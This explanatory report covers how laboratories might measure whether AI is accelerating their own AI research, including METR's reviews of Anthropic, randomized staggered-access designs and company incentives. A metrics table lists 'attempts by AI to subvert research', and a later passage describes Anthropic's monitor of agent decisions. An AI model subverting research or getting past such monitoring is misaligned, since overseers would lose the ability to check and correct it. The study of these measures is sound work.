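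Cotra's summary of the policy contrasts automation by AI with acceleration in compute or other inputs. Someone who reads this literally might exclude all growth in compute, even compute that Anthropic bought because AI had made more experiments possible. That would be a mistake if the purpose is to detect a feedback loop. The policy would be clearer if it stated whether compute should stay on its old trend in the counterfactual.

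### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Before METR made its own estimate of the pace, it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks of automated research. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and relied partly on later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

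METR mainly criticized a staff survey, which had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse. The wording could also affect the answers, and METR's earlier research had shown how poorly people judge AI's effect on their work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. In addition, METR wrote that the argument did not account for a large acceleration before AI fully automates research, which the two sides were discussing by autumn.

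Much of the other evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, as well as the survey. Anthropic had shared some of this with METR, but other readers had only the company's summaries.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall acceleration above 2 seemed plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

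METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The uncertainty is large enough that a central estimate of 1.9 or 2.1 is a poor basis for deciding whether a company has crossed a threshold of 2.

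In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it has already met it. The policy's wording supports that view, because the threshold also covers a doubled pace that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed. METR's estimate is already close to 2, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year.

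The best reason for doubt is the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic was progressing unusually slowly for part of that period, its fastest earlier rate was higher than METR's average. For example, if the average was 15 points a year and the fastest sustained rate was 18, a current rate of 28.5 would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest rate. On the other hand, AI may have helped during 2025, which would have raised METR's baseline and made the recent acceleration look smaller. To settle whether the first condition is met, Anthropic would have to state which earlier period it uses and publish the scores from it.

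## Which designs a laboratory could use to monitor acceleration

To monitor acceleration, a laboratory has to measure how fast its models are improving and estimate how fast they would improve without AI's help, and no single design does both.

| Design | Question it could answer inside a laboratory | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in a capability index | Are models improving faster than before? | Many things besides AI can speed up progress |
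| Staggered access to a new model | How much more do teams produce in their first weeks with the new model than with the old one? | The comparison ends before slow gains appear |
| Difference-in-differences between early and late users | Did early users' output grow more after they adopted a tool? | Teams choose when to adopt |
| Synthetic control | Did this laboratory speed up more than its rivals? | The rivals use AI too |
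| Judged transcripts | How long might the recorded work have taken without AI? | The answer is only a soft upper bound on uplift |

Tracking a capability trend takes the least work of these designs because it doesn't require waiting for a model. But a trend can't identify a cause. For example, the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 may have come from reasoning models.

Tracking the trend also requires tests that the newest models can't finish. Anthropic quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. If a laboratory runs out of hard tasks, its models' scores may flatten even while the models are improving faster.

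### Rival laboratories as donors

Suppose every laboratory would gain 15 index points a year without AI, and AI adds another 15 at one laboratory and 9 at each of its rivals. That laboratory then gains 30 points a year, while a synthetic control built from the rivals gains 24, so the estimated effect of AI is 6 points instead of 15. If AI helped all the laboratories equally, the estimate would be zero.

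Laboratories also learn from each other's papers and products, so a discovery that AI makes at one laboratory can raise the scores of its donors. There are few donors, and with four rivals the smallest possible placebo p-value is 1/5. A laboratory ahead of all the others would have no good match among them.

Comparing rivals can still show whether one laboratory has pulled away from the rest, but the reason could be AI, more compute or better researchers.

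### A staggered access plan

A laboratory controls who can use its unreleased models, so it can create its own comparison group. Suppose it has 40 teams and a new model ready for internal use.

1. Draw lots. Teams that need the model at once, such as those testing its safety, stay out of the study. Among the 40 others, chance picks 20 to get access now and 20 to wait six weeks. Whole teams wait together, because close colleagues share code and techniques.
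2. Fix the analysis plan before the draw. It names the main outcome, the dates, the statistical model and the treatment of teams that disband or do no work for a week.
3. Choose outcomes that AI can't easily inflate. For research teams, these might be the number of experiments finished, the time from a proposal to a result, and the scores that reviewers give to a random sample of results without knowing which model the team had.
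4. Log access across teams. Someone on a waiting team may ask a friend with access to run a prompt, so the log should record whom each request was for.
5. Record every team's compute and headcount each week.
6. Give the waiting teams access on the planned date, whatever the early results look like.

The main analysis compares teams by the wave they drew, even if some ignored the new model or got it early. This gives the effect of access. To estimate the effect of use, the laboratory can divide that result by the difference in use between the waves, as in the Copilot trials. Because the start dates are random, the laboratory can also use the exact test for random start times.

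The compute record matters because teams share chips. Suppose the first wave runs so many extra experiments that its output rises 30%, while longer queues cut the waiting teams' output by 10%. The first wave then produces 44% more than the waiting teams, but the laboratory as a whole produces only 10% more. Giving each team a fixed quota of compute during the study keeps one team's experiments from delaying another's, but the study then estimates the model's direct effect rather than its total effect.

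Simply adjusting the results for compute or headcount would be a mistake if the new model changed either one. For example, a manager may move two engineers off a team because the model now does their work.

### How small an effect could 40 teams detect?

For each team, the analyst takes the logarithm of output after the start date and subtracts the logarithm of output before it. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 0.3, so that output often rises by 35% or falls by 26% for reasons unrelated to the model. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is

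$$0.3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}} \approx 0.095$$

The true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors for the design to have an 80% chance of finding a significant effect. That is 0.27 on the logarithmic scale, or about 30%.

A single new model may well add less than that. In the calibration by Whitfill, Cunningham and their colleagues, a 15% gain from one Claude model to the next would be enough for acceleration at Anthropic to sustain itself. A study of 40 teams would detect a gain that size only about 31% of the time, so a laboratory could reach that threshold and still report no significant effect.

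| Teams with access / waiting | Standard deviation | Standard error | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 30 | 0.3 | 0.110 | 36% |
| 20 / 20 | 0.3 | 0.095 | 30% |
| 72 / 72 | 0.3 | 0.050 | 15% |
| 20 / 20 | 0.15 | 0.047 | 14% |
| 20 / 20, average of four rollouts | 0.3 | 0.047 | 14% |

Few laboratories have 144 comparable teams. A less noisy outcome measure would help, but research output is hard to measure precisely. It is more practical to repeat the study with each new model, provided the laboratory randomly assigns the teams again each time. Combining the results from four models gives their average gain, which could hide a large gain from one of them.

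#### How long should teams wait?

Some gains take much longer than six weeks to appear. A team may test more ideas in its first month with a new model, but the laboratory might not learn which of them improve a large model until it trains one several months later. Suppose the gain is 5% in the first month and grows by 5 percentage points each month. A one-month study would have little chance of detecting the 5% gain, even though the gain would reach 30% in the sixth month.

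If the new model raises output by 15%, keeping 20 teams on the old one for six weeks loses the equivalent of 18 weeks of one team's work, less than 1% of what the 40 teams do in a year. A six-month wait loses 78 team-weeks, or almost 4%. By then, the laboratory would probably have a still newer model, and the waiting teams would be two versions behind.

A compromise is to have only five teams wait six months for the new model. The total waiting time is about the same as when 20 teams wait six weeks, but the smallest detectable effect rises to about 49%. Even a long study misses gains that reach every team at once, such as when teams with the new model improve the training software that everyone uses.

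### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

The right design also depends on what a company's safety framework requires it to detect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the frameworks in force in March 2026. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

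The quantity to estimate is researcher uplift at OpenAI relative to 2024, when many programmers already used some AI. Anthropic's threshold instead concerns the overall pace of progress. If the assistant described in OpenAI's threshold doubled a researcher's effective labour, Greenblatt's formula implies that software progress would be only 1.46 times as fast, with research compute remaining on its old trend. OpenAI could therefore pass its threshold long before its pace of progress doubled.

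OpenAI could approximate a randomized comparison with 2024 working conditions by chaining together staggered studies of successive models. If four models each added 15%, the combined uplift would be a factor of 1.75. With 40 teams in each study, the 95% interval would run from about 1.2 to 2.5. OpenAI would also need to know how much a human assistant adds to a researcher's output, which would require separate research.

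Google DeepMind's framework also covers machine learning research and development. Chan and colleagues report that it recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. This implies that the estimand is the research acceleration one model could cause, measured as the pace of progress with the model divided by the pace without it. To make that measurable, the company would have to specify how large an acceleration is significant and over what period. A model may be able to speed up research before anyone has used it for that, in which case logs of past use would give too low an estimate. The company would therefore need to test the model's abilities as well.

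### Measures of automation and measures of its effect

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its consequences. Most measure how much AI does or how well people oversee it. The table groups the metrics by how they might help estimate AI's effect on research.

| Metrics | Use in a causal estimate |
|---|---|
| Performance of people, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Random assignment gives the effect on those tasks |
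| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | An outcome that tracks the pace of progress, whatever the cause |
| Researchers' time by activity | Shows the share of time spent coding, which production functions require |
| Headcount and researchers' performance; compute by use | Show whether other inputs grew too |
| AI's scores on research tasks | Can serve as a measure of how capable each new model is |
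| Staff surveys; AI's role in major decisions; AI's permissions; compute's share of research spending | Describe automation, with little causal use alone |
| Tests of oversight; tests for misaligned behaviour; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research | Describe the need for oversight and how well it works |

Compute's share of spending can be a misleading measure of automation. If a laboratory spends $2 billion on compute and $1 billion on everything else, the share is 67%. If chip prices then rise by half, the share becomes 75% even if AI does no more of the work. Headcount, by contrast, can understate automation. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so a laboratory may hire more people while AI takes over many of their tasks.

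They also note that progress may depend on one task that only people can do, such as setting the direction of research. AI could then do almost everything else without speeding up progress much, and automating that last task would speed up progress a lot but change the metrics only slightly.

#### Anthropic's three measurements

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees AI agents, and how it allocates compute. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the details.

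For the first measurement, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its records for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

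The 26% describes who leads the work, so it doesn't measure uplift. Claude might lead a task without finishing it sooner than a person would, and the July sample probably includes tasks that people took on only because Claude could lead them. If Anthropic also recorded how long each kind of task takes, it could use the ratings in a causal study, comparing categories where Claude took the lead early with those where it took the lead later. Claude probably took over the most suitable tasks first, though, so the gains in the early categories may overstate later ones.

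The oversight figures are not direct evidence about acceleration. A monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the roughly 50 with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

The compute figures cover one week in July. Safety research received about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, or about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers these shares conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capabilities. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The company would have to publish figures for a longer period to support a causal estimate.

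Anthropic calls the measurements prototypes. Comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent checks.

### What a company gains from a high or low estimate

A company could want a high estimate of AI's benefits in its marketing, where it can help attract customers and recruits, and a low one in its risk report, where exceeding a safety threshold can bring new duties. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may understate automation for fear of government intervention.

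A company can get a low number without falsifying anything. Suppose the true acceleration is 2.1 and the company can choose from three reasonable metrics and three reasonable baselines. If the nine resulting estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest will be about 1.65 on average. Real estimates share data, which makes the gap between the lowest estimate and the true value smaller, but errors common to all of them can be larger than that gap.

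Baselines can also change between versions of a policy. Chan and colleagues quote an earlier version of Anthropic's threshold that refers to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The July 2026 version uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress was uneven in the earlier years, the newer baseline is harder to double. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose it for that reason, and either baseline is defensible.

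A company's choice of which quantity to estimate can matter even more. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a threshold that a company reaches when AI's contribution alone doubles the pace of AI research. If research compute grew eightfold in two years and researcher uplift reached 3.5, AI research would go about five times as fast. But AI would account for only a doubling, so the company would just be reaching the threshold.

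Small details in how a metric is defined can also affect the result. Kwa notes that Anthropic's figure for code per person counts anyone who has written code in the past twelve months. If salespeople start merging an occasional change, the average falls even if no engineer has slowed down. Kwa thinks such changes are unlikely to explain much of the eightfold rise, but an outsider would need the underlying records to check.

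Competition gives companies another reason to keep those records private. If only one laboratory shares its figures, it may help its rivals and attract regulators' attention. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, consider laboratories best placed to monitor how much AI automates their research. But according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

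### Outside access, preregistration and confidential reporting

Outside evaluators can examine the raw data and try metrics that the company didn't choose. Of the three remedies, only this one can uncover an error in the records. But it takes a lot of skilled labour, and every additional person with access could leak secrets. It also depends on the company's goodwill. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to carry out its assessment. Evaluators who rely on invitations may hesitate to publish an unwelcome result.

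The terms of access can reduce this problem. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Using several organizations makes it harder for a company to replace a critic quietly, but it also lets more people learn the company's secrets.

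Preregistration is a cheaper option, in which the company deposits its metric, baseline and analysis plan with an outside body before it sees the results. The outside body can keep them sealed until the study ends. The company can then no longer pick the lowest of nine estimates, or abandon an unwelcome study without anyone knowing it existed. But it can still choose a favourable baseline at the start, and preregistration doesn't reveal errors in the data.

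A fixed test can become useless within a year if models solve all its tasks. The plan should include a rule for replacing tests, which could require running both the old and new tests on several models so that analysts can compare scores across the two.

Kaplan discusses a related proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Under this proposal, laboratories would agree in advance on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Limits based on loss alone would miss gains from reinforcement learning.

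Confidential reporting makes it less risky for companies to disclose sensitive figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up systems for this, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. They list the distribution of compute and AI's role in major decisions among the things companies could report. But the public has to trust the government's interpretation of data that the public can't see, and the government needs staff who can judge an estimate of acceleration.

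Aggregate figures can also hide the laboratory that is speeding up the most. If four laboratories progress at 1.2 times their old pace and a fifth at 2.2 times, the average is 1.4. Readers of the published average would miss the fifth laboratory's acceleration, which a regulator would see if it received each laboratory's figures.
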